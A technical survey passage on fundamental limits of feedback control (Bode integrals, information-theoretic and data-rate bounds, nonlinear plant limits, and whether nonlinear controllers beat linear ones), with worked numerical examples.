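The inequality also limits the size of signals. The talk *An Information Theoretic Viewpoint to Performance Bounds of Feedback Systems* (Martins, 2006) shows that if the disturbance is Gaussian white noise, the error variance is at least the disturbance variance times the product of $|\lambda_i|^2$. For $\lambda=2$ and a disturbance variance of 1, the error variance is at least 4 and the correction variance is at least 3. The linear rule $u_k = -1.5\,x_k$ attains both minimums, so a neural network cannot do better on either measure.

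Some causal controllers cannot meet the stability condition. If the plant is unstable, the disturbance is Gaussian, and the controller's correction has a maximum size, a run of disturbances will eventually push the state beyond recovery. The mean square of the state then grows without limit, so the theorem does not apply to such a loop.

### From entropy to a one-sided bound on the spectrum

To restate the inequality in terms of frequency, the error needs a spectrum. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, require the error to be asymptotically stationary, which means that its correlation at each time lag settles to a constant. The sensitivity-like function from the previous section is then

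$$S(\omega) = \sqrt{F_e(\omega)/F_d(\omega)},$$

where $F_e$ and $F_d$ are the power spectra of error and disturbance. With a linear, time-invariant controller this is the ordinary $|S|$.

Among all signals with spectrum $F$, a stationary Gaussian signal has the highest entropy rate, namely the average of $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e F)$ over frequency. If the disturbance is Gaussian it attains this value, while the error may fall short of it. Subtracting one from the other gives

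$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2 S(\omega)\,d\omega \;\ge\; \bar h(e)-\bar h(d)\;\ge\;\sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i| .$$

An exact balance also exists, if one keeps the terms that this one-sided bound discards. Fang, Ishii and Chen, in *Control over Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels*, derive it for a loop whose feedback passes through a channel with Gaussian noise $n$:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2 S(\omega)\,d\omega = J(e) - J(d) + \bar I(n;e) + \bar I(x_1;n,e).$$

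Here $\bar I$ is mutual information per step, and the negentropy rate $J$ is how many bits per step a signal's entropy is below that of a stationary Gaussian signal with the same spectrum. For the controller in the previous section that pushed up or down by half a unit, $J(e)$ is 0.16 bits. For the one that added Gaussian noise to its correction, $\bar I(n;e)$ is half a bit.

The term $-J(d)$ has the opposite sign, so a non-Gaussian disturbance can take the average below Bode's total. Suppose $v_k$ is Gaussian white noise of variance 1, and the disturbance is $v_k + 1$ if the magnitude of $v_{k-1}$ exceeded its median and $v_k - 1$ otherwise. This disturbance has a variance of 2, and because its spectrum is flat, no linear controller with a delay can reduce that variance. A nonlinear controller can cancel the extra ±1. The error is then $v_k$, and the controller uses its magnitude to compute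 the next correction. With a stable plant, $S$ is 0.71 at every frequency and the average is −0.5 bits. The entropy inequality still holds, with equality, because the disturbance and the error have the same entropy rate.

The result therefore depends on the Gaussian assumption. If an engineer measures attenuation at every frequency, the disturbance may have structure that its spectrum does not show. The measurement does not necessarily mean that the controller is noncausal or that the theorem is wrong.

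Bode's integral also counts the controller's unstable poles, which the entropy bound omits. Okano, Ishii and Hara explain in *Sensitivity analysis of networked control systems via an information theoretic approach* that the bound omits them because the controller starts from a known state. Their simulations also show how loose the bound can be. They ran one plant with two linear controllers, each with an unstable pole, and added noise of variance 1 at both the plant's input and its sensor. The entropy bound on the average of $\log_2 S$ was 0.07 bits for both controllers. Bode's formula gave 0.16 and 0.59 bits, and the simulated values were 1.38 and 6.23 bits.

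The bound for the second controller is 0.07 bits, far below the simulated 6.23, although Okano and colleagues describe the bounds as fairly close to the simulated values. Sensor noise is the main reason for the difference. The controller multiplies a sudden change in its measurement by 71, which accounts for 6.16 bits. Okano and colleagues also derive a separate bound for sensor noise that allows for this gain. It is 6.2305 bits, against a simulated 6.2319.

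Their theorem covers plants with several inputs and equally many outputs. $F_e$ and $F_d$ are then matrices, and the sensitivity-like function uses their determinants. The bound applies to all the channels together, so a controller may suppress one error by amplifying another at the same frequency.

### Limits of the sensitivity-like function

Martins and colleagues point out that the sensitivity-like function $S$ of a nonlinear loop depends on the disturbance. Suppose a controller subtracts $0.9\,d_{k-1}$, as in the autoregressive example of the previous section, but its corrections are capped at a magnitude of 1. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1, the corrections almost never reach the cap, and $S$ is almost the same as without it. If the same disturbance is a thousand times larger, the corrections are negligible and $S$ is close to 1 everywhere. The bound holds in both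 cases, but $S$ at one disturbance level can't be used to predict $S$ at the other.

Some loops have no sensitivity-like function. For example, if a controller alternates between two modes and each stay lasts twice as long as the one before, the spectrum of the error may never settle. The inequality between entropy rates still applies to such a loop.

Another approach is to bound the error at each step and dispense with spectra. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, prove that for every $p \ge 1$

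$$\bigl(\mathbb E|e_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p} \;\ge\; \frac{2^{\,h(d_k|d_1,\dots,d_{k-1})}}{2\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{p+1}{p}\right)(p\,\mathrm e)^{1/p}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\mathrm e$ is the base of natural logarithms. Larger values of $p$ give more weight to large errors, and as $p$ goes to infinity the left-hand side becomes the largest possible error. The disturbance may have any distribution and need not be stationary. The open loop must take at least one step to respond, and its starting state must be independent of the disturbance.

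For example, suppose that $d_k = 0.9\,d_{k-1}+v_k$ and $v_k$ is uniform between −1 and 1. The disturbance can reach 10. The conditional entropy is 1 bit, so the largest possible error is at least $2^1/2 = 1$, and a controller that subtracts $0.9\,d_{k-1}$ attains this bound. Fang and Zhu explicitly apply the bound to machine-learning controllers, since a trained network in the loop is also a causal map from inputs to outputs. However, the bound does not include the plant's eigenvalues, so it is weaker than the variance bound above for an unstable plant with Gaussian white noise.

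### A feedback channel of limited capacity

So far the feedback path could carry any amount of information. If it is a radio link or a coarse sensor, a separate limit applies. Martins derived this limit in a 2004 doctoral thesis, *Information theoretic aspects of the control and the mode estimation*, for a loop in which an encoder reads the plant's output and sends symbols over a channel of capacity $C$ to a decoder, which turns them into corrections.

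Everything the corrections contain about the disturbance and the starting state has to pass through the channel. In the long run, therefore,

$$nC \;\ge\; I(x_1,d^n;u^n) = I(d^n;u^n) + I(x_1;u^n|d^n) \;\ge\; I(d^n;u^n) + I(x_1;e^n).$$

The last step holds because the corrections and the errors determine each other once the disturbance is known. It also uses the independence of $x_1$ and the disturbance, which means that knowing the disturbance cannot make the errors less informative about $x_1$. Stability requires $I(x_1;e^n)$ to grow by at least $\sum\log_2|\lambda_i|$ per step, so only the remaining capacity is available for cancelling disturbances.

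To shrink a Gaussian disturbance, the corrections must contain information about it. Reducing a variance from 1 to ¼, for example, takes at least 1 bit per sample. At a frequency where the loop multiplies the disturbance by $S<1$, the corrections need at least $\log_2(1/S)$ bits about that component. At a frequency where the loop amplifies, the minimum is zero, and it can't be negative. Amplification therefore earns no credit, and the result is

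$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\{0,-\log_2 S(\omega)\}\,d\omega \;\le\; C-\sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i| .$$

Take $\lambda = 2$ and $C = 3$ bits per step. Stabilising the plant uses 1 bit, which leaves at most 2 bits of attenuation, averaged over the whole frequency range. If the controller spreads this evenly over half the range, $S$ can be no lower than 1/16 there. Bode's integral alone would permit any depth of attenuation in that half, given enough amplification in the other. With a 3-bit channel, the 2-bit limit holds however large the amplification is.

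The causality bound also applies, so 2 bits of attenuation require at least 3 bits of amplification. The table combines the two bounds for $\lambda = 2$, assuming that the loop spreads the maximum allowed attenuation evenly over half the range.

| Capacity $C$ (bits per step) | Largest attenuation area (bits) | Lowest $S$ over half the range | Geometric mean of $S$ over the other half, at least |
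|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/16 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/64 | 256 |

These figures show only what the bounds rule out, so a real controller may do worse. The derivation also requires the disturbance to be Gaussian with a settled spectrum. The error must have a settled spectrum too if the result is to be an integral over frequency. Finally, the decoder's starting values must not contain information about the disturbance. Martins and Dahleh note that a decoder that starts from a fixed state meets this condition.

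Capacity above the threshold does not guarantee stability either, since, as Martins and Dahleh point out, the mean square of the state may still be unbounded. For example, a link that delivers an exact real number 70% of the time and nothing otherwise has infinite capacity. But with $\lambda = 2$, each loss multiplies the variance of the controller's uncertainty by at least 4, and a run of $m$ losses has probability $0.3^m$. The contributions of these runs to the mean square grow like $(4\times0.3)^m = 1.2^m$, so their sum diverges under every controller. Shannon capacity is a long-run average, so it does not account for whether information arrives in time to stabilize the plant.

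Channel noise affects amplification too. Fang, Chen and Ishii, in *Fundamental Limitations of Feedback and Networked Feedback Systems*, bound the power gain, which is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the root-mean-square size of a disturbance. For a channel with Gaussian noise and a power limit, and a decoder that never maps two different received signals to the same output, the power gain is at least

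$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{2C}}{2^{2C}-1}}\;\prod_{|\lambda_i|>1}|\lambda_i| .$$

For $\lambda = 2$, this bound is 2 with a perfect channel, 2.02 with a 3-bit channel and 2.14 with a 1.5-bit channel. The 1.5-bit value is only slightly higher than the perfect-channel value, even though the capacity limit already restricts attenuation to half a bit. The capacity limit is therefore more informative than this bound for a plant near the limit of what its channel can stabilise.

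### Continuous time and switching plants

Continuous time requires a different measure of uncertainty. As the sampling interval of a smooth signal shrinks, each sample becomes almost predictable from the one before, and its conditional differential entropy falls without limit. Li and Hovakimyan (2013), in *Bode-like Integral for Continuous-Time Closed-Loop Systems in the Presence of Limited Information*, use mutual information rates instead. In the notation above, they use the difference $\bar I(e;u)-\bar I(d;u)$. Error and disturbance differ only by the correction, so they are equally uncertain once the correction is known, and that uncertainty cancels. The difference equals exactly $\bar h(e)-\bar h(d)$ in discrete time, and it can remain finite in continuous time even when the two entropy rates do not exist.

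Wan, Li and Hovakimyan (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems*, state the resulting bound for a linear plant with any causal controller:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\ln S(\omega)\,d\omega \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i ,$$

where the $p_i$ are the unstable poles, now expressed as growth rates per second (for a complex pole, the real part counts). A deviation that grows like $e^{3t}$ contributes 3 natural units, or 4.3 bits, per second. Sampling the same plant every $\delta$ seconds gives a discrete pole of $e^{3\delta}$ and the same cost per second, so the two versions agree. The spectral form requires a stationary Gaussian disturbance. Without stationarity, the bound on mutual information rates remains.

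Wan and colleagues add sensor noise and bound four sensitivity-like functions, which describe how each noise source affects the plant's input and output. For the two that describe the effects of sensor noise, they divide the integrand by $\omega^2$ because the logarithm in it would otherwise make the integral diverge at high frequencies. Some of these bounds depend on the plant's unstable zeros, which are rates at which an input can grow without producing any output.

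Li and Hovakimyan, in *Bode-Like Integral for Stochastic Switched Systems in the Presence of Limited Information*, drop the assumption of time-invariance for the plant as well as the controller. Both may switch randomly between modes, as happens in a networked loop when communication conditions change. A logarithmic integral still constrains the loop.

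## Replacing the linear plant with a nonlinear one

Every bound for an unstable linear plant contains a sum over the plant's unstable poles, but a nonlinear plant has no such poles. Some control theorists replace the sum with a measure of how fast uncertainty about the plant's state grows, which leads to bounds in bits. Others treat the plant as a map from input signals to output signals and ask which outputs it cannot produce.

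### The data-rate theorem

The bounds in bits generalise the data-rate theorem for linear plants. By this theorem, a controller can stabilise a linear plant through a feedback link only if the link carries at least $\sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i|$ bits per step on average. Stabilisation used up this much of the channel capacity in the previous section.

A counting argument shows why a controller needs about 1 bit per step when the plant doubles every deviation. With $n$ received bits, the controller can distinguish at most $2^n$ cases, so it can choose among at most $2^n$ lists of corrections. After $n$ steps, the plant has stretched an interval of possible states to $2^n$ times its original length. Each list of corrections only shifts the stretched interval, so the controller needs about $2^n$ lists, and therefore about $n$ bits, to bring every possible state back into the original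 interval.

With a linear plant, the required data rate is the same whether the controller has to hold the state at a point, keep it in a bounded region, or stop it from drifting away under noise. Garcia, Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Ergodicity Conditions for Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Under Information Constraints*, point out that these are three different problems for a nonlinear plant. To hold the state at a point, the required rate depends on the unstable eigenvalues of the plant's linear approximation there. To keep it in a region, the required rate is the invariance entropy, which is the rate at which the number of control sequences needed to do so grows with time. Neither result covers a plant with unbounded noise, which can push the state out of any bounded region under any controller. In that case, the most one can ask for is that the state settle into steady long-run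 statistics.

### Yüksel's theorem

Serdar Yüksel treats this noisy case in *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels*. The plant is

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,w_k) + B\,u_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is noise, independent from step to step. Let $J(x,w)$ be the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the state. The size of its determinant is the factor by which one step of the plant multiplies a small volume of states. If the loop is stable, then

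$$\bar I \;\ge\; \limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mathbb E\,\log_2|\det J(x_k,w_k)| .$$

Here $\bar I$ is the directed information per step from sensor to controller, which is the information each received message adds to the earlier ones about the signals sent so far. It cannot exceed the capacity of the link. "Stable" means only that the entropy of the state does not grow in proportion to time, so any loop whose state has a bounded mean square is stable in this sense. The starting state must have finite entropy, and $f$ must be invertible in $x$ for every value of the noise.

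The proof keeps an account of the controller's uncertainty about the state. Let $m^k$ stand for the messages received up to step $k$. Then

$$h(x_{k+1}|m^k) \;\ge\; h(x_k|m^k) + \mathbb E\log_2|\det J(x_k,w_k)| .$$

The correction does not change the uncertainty, because its value is available to the controller, and the noise can only add uncertainty. The next message then reduces the uncertainty by the information it contains. Since uncertainty cannot grow steadily in a stable loop, the messages must supply information at least as fast as the plant expands volume.

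Invertibility matters because a plant that maps different states to the same state removes uncertainty without any control. For example, the chaotic rule $x_{k+1}=2x_k^2-1$, used earlier as a disturbance, maps $x$ and $-x$ to the same value. Its average expansion is 1 bit per step, yet a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there without a controller.

The control action must also enter additively. If it changes how strongly the plant expands, as a brake might, the Jacobian depends on the policy and the expression becomes much harder to compute.

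To recover Bode's formula, Yüksel takes a linear plant whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are all unstable, a time-invariant controller, and a link that adds stationary Gaussian noise $v$ to the signal. The directed information is then the entropy rate of the received signal minus that of $v$. For Gaussian signals, this difference is the average of $\log_2|S|$ over frequency, where $S$ describes the response of the received signal to the noise. The right-hand side of the theorem's inequality is $\sum\log_2|\lambda_i|$, so the theorem gives Bode's formula with $\ge$ in place of the equals sign.

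Part of this argument still holds with a nonlinear plant. The directed information is still a difference of entropy rates, because the link only adds noise. If the received signal has a settled spectrum, the previous section's step from entropy to spectra also works, so the average of $\log_2 S(\omega)$ is at least the average of $\log_2|\det J|$. Here $S$ is now the sensitivity-like function from link noise to received signal.

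### Dependence on the visited states

The right-hand side averages over the states the loop visits, which depend partly on the controller. Suppose a plant with one state variable has slope 2 when the state is within 1 of the origin and slope 1.1 farther out, with a narrow smooth transition that we can ignore. Each step near the origin counts as $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and each step farther out counts as $\log_2 1.1 \approx 0.14$ bits.

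A policy that spends 90% of its time near the origin needs at least $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.14=0.91$ bits per step, while one that spends 20% of its time there needs at least 0.31. If the link adds Gaussian noise as above, the geometric mean of $S$ is at least 1.88 under the first policy and 1.24 under the second.

The total is therefore no longer the same for every controller, and Bode's conservation law becomes a one-sided bound whose value depends on the policy. A controller can lower this bound by holding the state where the plant expands less. But holding the example plant near $x=5$ takes a push of about −1.4 at every step, and it keeps the state away from the origin, which is a problem for any task centred there.

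A task can remove this freedom. If the specification requires the state to be within 1 of the origin at least 90% of the time, 0.91 bits per step is a lower bound for every controller that meets it, linear or not. Applying the theorem to a trained policy therefore requires knowing where the task forces the state to be. Without that knowledge, the only bound left is the smallest value of $\log_2|\det J|$ over the whole state space, which is 0.14 bits in the example.

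The bound also doesn't establish how much information is enough. For plants with additive Gaussian noise, Garcia and colleagues cite a construction from Yüksel's paper that achieves steady statistics over a noiseless link. Applied to the example, it shows that 2 bits per step suffice, far more than the lower bound of 0.14. Capacity isn't the only requirement. Yüksel proves that a time-invariant scheme with finitely many internal states fails if the slope stays above 1 far from the origin and the noise can take any value, because the plant's state, once far enough out, has a positive probability of never coming back.

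Garcia and colleagues prove the same average bound by tracking how volumes of states grow. They assume that the loop visits each region of the state space with a definite long-run frequency, the same in almost every run, instead of assuming that the entropy of the state grows slowly. An engineer who knows the plant's Jacobian can therefore estimate the average from one long recording of the loop.

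### Contracting directions

A determinant multiplies expansion in some directions by contraction in others, so the bound can miss an instability. *Ergodicity of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Garcia, Kawan and Yüksel, 2021) gives the example of a linear plant with eigenvalues 2 and ½. Its determinant is 1, so the average is 0 bits, although the data-rate theorem requires 1 bit. This is why the reduction to Bode's formula needed all the eigenvalues to be unstable.

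Their remedy is to compute the determinant for a subset of the state variables and take the largest bound that any permitted subset gives. They also apply it to a nonlinear plant:

$$x_{k+1} = (x_k^3+x_k)(1+y_k^2)+u_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = \tfrac12 y_k + w_k+u'_k .$$

The second variable halves at each step without control. The original bound subtracts 1 bit for that shrinkage, and the refined bound does not. But the refined bound depends on the choice of coordinates. It can use a subset of the variables only if that subset's determinant stays away from zero everywhere, and a change of variables can leave no subset that qualifies.

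Engineers sometimes estimate expansion directly from a simulated trajectory, by multiplying the Jacobians along it and adding up the logarithms of the singular values above 1. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) describes this diagnostic for a simulated walker and cautions that it is not automatically a data-rate threshold. A stable linear plant shows how it can mislead over a short window. Take

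$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Over one step, the largest singular value is about 10, which gives 3.3 bits. Over five steps, the result falls to 0.33 bits per step. Over ten steps it is zero, which is correct because both eigenvalues are 0.5.

*Topological entropy of nonlinear time-varying systems* (2025) derives bounds on topological entropy for nonlinear plants that change over time. The bounds use the Jacobian over all reachable states and don't require knowing how often the system visits each one. Topological entropy counts every distinguishable path, not just the typical ones, so the bounds describe a different quantity from Yüksel's average.

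### The entropy rate when control stops

The data-rate theorem gives a threshold for stability but doesn't say how much information precise control takes. Leighton and colleagues address this in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, which they posted in July 2026 and revised in November. For a controller that keeps a noisy plant in a steady state with distribution $\rho$, their bound compares the information rate $\dot I$ from the state to the control actions with $\dot S_p$, the rate at which the state's entropy would start to rise if control stopped:

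$$\dot I \;\ge\; \dot S_p .$$

In a steady state, control must remove entropy as fast as the plant's own motion adds it, and a control action can remove only as much entropy as it contains information about the state. This result allows the controller to use its whole history but requires the plant to be Markovian, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state.

Their simplest example has no eigenvalues at all. A bit flips at random between 0 and 1 at rate $\gamma$, and the controller can flip it too, with the aim of keeping it at 0 for a fraction $\rho_0$ of the time. The bound is

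$$\dot I \;\ge\; (2\rho_0-1)\,\gamma\,\ln\frac{\rho_0}{1-\rho_0}.$$

For $\gamma=1$ and $\rho_0=0.7$ this gives $0.4\times0.847=0.34$ nats per unit time, or 0.49 bits. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.)

With these numbers, the optimal controller flips a wrong bit at rate 2.33 and a correct bit at rate 0.43. These are the rates at which the bit's uncontrolled motion would run if time went backwards, and they attain the bound exactly. A controller that flipped only wrong bits would do so at rate 1.33 and, by the paper's formula, would use about 0.46 nats. It would need more information because never flipping a correct bit requires knowing more about the state than meeting the target does.

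For a plant that drifts with velocity $F(x)$ and diffuses with coefficient $D$, the passive entropy rate is

$$\dot S_p = \bigl\langle \nabla\!\cdot F\bigr\rangle + D\,\bigl\langle|\nabla\ln\rho|^2\bigr\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets average over $\rho$. The divergence $\nabla\cdot F$ is the rate at which the drift expands volume, so the first term is the continuous-time counterpart of Yüksel's average over visited states. The second is the cost of resisting diffusion, and it grows as $\rho$ gets narrower.

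Leighton and colleagues apply this to a particle in a "Mexican hat", a two-dimensional energy landscape with a peak at the origin and a circular valley of radius 1 around it. Near the peak, small deviations grow at rate 1 in both directions, so the data-rate theorem requires 2 nats per unit time. At a point in the valley, no direction is unstable, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The passive entropy rate gives a useful bound whether the target is the peak or a point in the valley. The table shows the smallest information rate, in nats per unit time, that their formulas allow for a given mean-square distance from the target.

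| Mean-square distance from target | Target on the peak | Target in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 41.6 | 37.6 |
| 0.01 | 402 | 398 |

At high precision, the peak target requires about 4 nats more information than the valley target, which matches the difference in the drift's expansion at the two places (+2 on the peak and −2 in the valley). Almost all the remaining information is needed to resist diffusion. An engineer who looked only at unstable eigenvalues would conclude that the valley target needs no feedback, and would underestimate the information needed for the peak target by a factor of 20 at a mean-square distance of 0.1.

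The bound is looser when control is weak. With no controller, the particle's mean-square distance from the peak is 1.58, while the formula gives a lower bound of 1.28 at zero information. In simulations, a controller that reverses the uncontrolled motion comes close to the bound for both targets, and Leighton and colleagues conjecture that such controllers are near-optimal more generally. If the target distribution is wider than the one the plant would reach by itself, the formula can turn negative, and then it gives no constraint. Contracting directions cause a similar problem, so in the linear case one has to project the state onto the unstable directions to recover the data-rate theorem.

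These information bounds do not restrict a controller with a perfect sensor and an unlimited link, because its information rate can be infinite. Any limit on such a controller must come from a different property of the plant.

### Outputs that the plant cannot produce

A controller cancels a disturbance by making the plant produce a matching output. Some plants can't produce every output from an input of finite energy. Take the linear plant

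$$y_k = u_k - 2u_{k-1}, \qquad k = 0,1,2,\dots$$

The plant can produce a single pulse $1,0,0,\dots$ only from the input $1,2,4,8,\dots$, which grows without limit. Every output it can produce from a finite-energy input satisfies $\sum_k 2^{-k}y_k=0$. The pulse violates this condition, and the closest output that satisfies it leaves 75% of the pulse's energy uncancelled. This bound doesn't depend on the controller, so no nonlinear controller can do better.

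Engineers call such a linear plant non-minimum-phase. *Performance limitations in sensitivity reduction for nonlinear plants* (Shamma, 1991) extends the term to nonlinear and time-varying plants whose range, the set of outputs they can produce, is deficient. A saturating actuator can cause this deficiency. For example, a plant whose output never exceeds 1 in magnitude can't cancel a pulse of height 2.

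Shamma's theorem concerns a band of frequencies and a bounded set of disturbances, including at least one that signals in the plant's range cannot approximate arbitrarily closely. If a sequence of stabilising controllers pushes the worst-case error energy in the band towards zero, the worst-case total error energy grows without limit. This is a waterbed effect for nonlinear plants, and it applies to every causal controller that stabilises the plant.

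The proof is by contradiction. If the total error energy stayed bounded, some subsequence of the errors would converge weakly, meaning that every fixed linear measurement of them converges. The errors have less and less energy in the band, so the limit has none there. A signal that begins at a definite time and has no energy in a band of frequencies must be zero everywhere, so the limit is zero. The plant's output, which is the disturbance minus the error, then converges to the disturbance. This contradicts the assumption that the disturbance is out of the plant's reach. Seron and colleagues use the same reasoning for a companion theorem on sensor noise.

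The proof uses causality in the claim about signals that begin at a definite time, and it doesn't use linearity. However, the theorem describes only what happens in the limit. An engineer who reduces the in-band error tenfold can't use it to determine how much amplification to expect elsewhere, whereas Bode's integral gives a minimum peak for each band and depth of attenuation.

### Lipschitz limits

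María Seron and Graham Goodwin published an explicit numerical bound in 1996. The proof is in *Nonlinear Control*, a chapter of the book on fundamental limitations by Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997). Let $S$ be the map from disturbance to error, and let $T$ be the negative of the map from sensor noise to output. For any feedback loop, linear or not, $S+T$ is the identity, so the two maps applied to the same signal add up to that signal.

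A map's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two signals. The Lipschitz constant of $S$ is at least 1 if the open loop has a deficient range, and that of $T$ is at least 1 if the open loop is unstable.

The first statement follows by contradiction. If the constant of $S$ were below 1, a standard theorem on contractions would make $T$, which is the identity minus $S$, invertible. But $T$ produces its outputs through the open loop, so its range is also deficient and it cannot be invertible.

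A pure delay also makes the range deficient, since the delayed output always starts with zero. One can then verify the bound directly. If two disturbances differ at only one step, the errors at that step differ by the same amount, because the loop hasn't had time to react.

$S$ has a value of 1 when there is no controller, so the bound shows only that feedback cannot bring every pair of disturbances closer together, not that it must amplify anything. The bound also does not depend on how unstable the plant is or how hard it is to invert. For a linear loop with a delay and a plant pole at 2, Bode's integral gives a geometric mean of 2 for $|S|$, so the peak must be at least 2, while the Lipschitz bound is still 1.

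Seron and colleagues acknowledge that a finite Lipschitz constant is a strong assumption. A controller that switches or resets its internal state at a threshold can turn two almost identical disturbances into clearly different errors. Its Lipschitz constant is then infinite, which makes the bound of 1 useless.

The bound does affect robustness. Let the modelling error be whatever one adds to the open loop to correct it. A loop designed for an imperfect model remains stable if the Lipschitz constant of this error, multiplied by that of $S$, is below 1. Because of the bound, this test can certify stability for a plant with a deficient range only against modelling errors with a Lipschitz constant below 1. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop may tolerate larger errors.

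### Cheap control

*Feedback limitations in nonlinear systems* (Braslavsky, Mayne and colleagues, 1999) gives a result with more informative numbers. It uses cheap control, in which the designer minimises the output energy plus a small multiple of the control energy, then lets that multiple go to zero. Any output energy that remains in the limit is due to the plant, because control energy no longer adds to the quantity being minimised.

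The remaining energy comes from the plant's zero dynamics, the internal motion that continues when the controller holds the output at zero. For example, the output might be the position of a cart with a broomstick balanced on it. If the cart stands still, the broomstick falls, so the zero dynamics are unstable and the controller has to move the cart. Braslavsky and colleagues show that, for a class of nonlinear plants, the smallest achievable output energy equals the least output energy needed to stabilise the zero dynamics.

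In a case with one internal variable $z$, the minimum has a simple formula. Let the output $y$ drive

$$\dot z = z + z^3 + y .$$

The least output energy from a starting value $z_0$ is $2z_0^2+z_0^4$. The output $y=-2(z+z^3)$ attains this minimum by making the zero dynamics run backwards, much like the optimal controller of the noisy bit. Without the cubic term, the minimum would be $2z_0^2$. The two values are almost equal at $z_0=0.1$, where they are 0.0201 and 0.02. At $z_0=3$ they are 99 and 18, so the linear approximation underestimates the minimum by a factor of more than 5.

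This limit applies to every stabilising controller and increases with the strength of the instability, unlike the Lipschitz bound. It also depends on the starting state, just as the information bounds depend on the visited states. But it measures the total energy of a transient that dies out, so it doesn't show how a controller must distribute its errors over frequency when disturbances keep arriving.

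## Finding which linear limits a nonlinear or time-varying controller can beat

Some limits on linear controllers come from the plant or from causality, and these apply to nonlinear controllers too. Others hold only because the controller is linear. Control theorists have mostly distinguished the two by studying linear plants. For these they can often compute the best linear controller exactly, then ask whether a nonlinear one does better. The answer depends on which disturbances the designer expects and on what the designer doesn't know about the plant.

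### Disturbances with finite energy

The standard worst-case measure is weighted sensitivity. The designer models the disturbance as the output of a filter whose input $v$ can be any signal of finite energy, and tries to minimise the largest ratio of the error's size to that of $v$, where size means the square root of energy. Khargonekar, Poolla and Tannenbaum (1985), in *Robust Control of Linear Time-Invariant Plants Using Periodic Compensation*, proved that time-varying linear controllers do no better on this measure than time-invariant ones. Khargonekar and Poolla (1986), in *Uniformly optimal control of linear time-invariant plants*, showed that nonlinear controllers do no better either.

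The plant $y_k = u_k - 2u_{k-1}$ from the previous section illustrates the reason. Let the disturbance be $d_k = 0.9\,d_{k-1} + v_k$ and the error $e_k = d_k - y_k$. Without control, the ratio of the size of $e$ to the size of $v$ can get arbitrarily close to 10. With control, the plant can produce only outputs that satisfy $\sum_k 2^{-k}y_k = 0$, so no controller can remove the component of $d$ along the sequence 1, ½, ¼, … from the error. If $v$ is that sequence, this component alone is 1.82 times the size of $v$. The linear rule $u_k = 0.9\,u_{k-1} - 0.45\,e_k$ turns every $v$ into an error of $1.82\,v$, so no nonlinear controller can achieve a smaller worst-case ratio.

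The general proof for linear controllers has the same two parts. The first part derives a lower bound from the component that the plant can't reach, and it doesn't use linearity. The second part, which is harder, shows that a linear time-invariant controller attains the bound. Khargonekar and colleagues rely on earlier work for this second part.

A related argument extends the waterbed effect to nonlinear controllers. Suppose the loop has a delay of at least one step and starts at rest, and the disturbance is a single pulse of height 1. The error also starts with a 1, because the controller has had no time to react. Jensen's formula, a standard result about analytic functions, implies that any finite-energy signal that starts with a 1 has a log magnitude spectrum that averages at least zero over frequency. The pulse itself has magnitude 1 at every frequency. A controller that cuts the pulse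 to one tenth over half the frequency range must therefore amplify it over the other half by a geometric mean of at least 10, however the controller computes its response.

### Disturbances that never die out

Many real disturbances don't fade over time as finite-energy ones do, and the designer may know only that they never exceed a certain size. The natural measure of performance is then the ratio of the largest error to the largest disturbance.

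Shamma and Dahleh (1991), in *Time-varying versus time-invariant compensation for rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, showed that time-varying linear control doesn't improve the worst-case ratio of peak output to peak disturbance. The worst disturbance can occur at any time, so a controller has to reject it equally well at all times, and varying the controller doesn't help. Dahleh and Shamma (1992), in *Rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, reached the same conclusion for nonlinear controllers under certain conditions. Those conditions matter, because Stoorvogel (1995), in *Nonlinear $L_1$ optimal controllers for linear systems*, showed that nonlinear controllers can achieve a strictly smaller ratio than any linear one.

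A one-step problem shows how this can happen. Three disturbances $w_1, w_2, w_3$ each lie between −1 and 1. The controller sees them and chooses one action $u$, which adds equally to four errors:

$$w_1+w_2+w_3+u,\quad w_1-w_2-w_3+u,\quad -w_1+w_2-w_3+u,\quad -w_1-w_2+w_3+u.$$

With no action, the largest possible error is 3. It occurs, for example, at $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, where only a negative $u$ reduces it. These four points add up to zero, so any linear rule's actions at them also add up to zero. At least one of those actions is therefore not negative, so no linear rule can bring the worst-case error below 3. A nonlinear rule can do better by setting $u$ to minus the midpoint of the largest and smallest of the four sums. At $(1,1,1)$ the sums are 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the action is −1 and every error has magnitude 2, which is also the worst case over all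 disturbances.

The best action for minimising the sum of squared errors would be minus the average of the four sums, which is a linear function of the data, whereas the best action for minimising the peak error is a midpoint between extremes, which is nonlinear. This is the basic reason why the answer depends on how error is measured.

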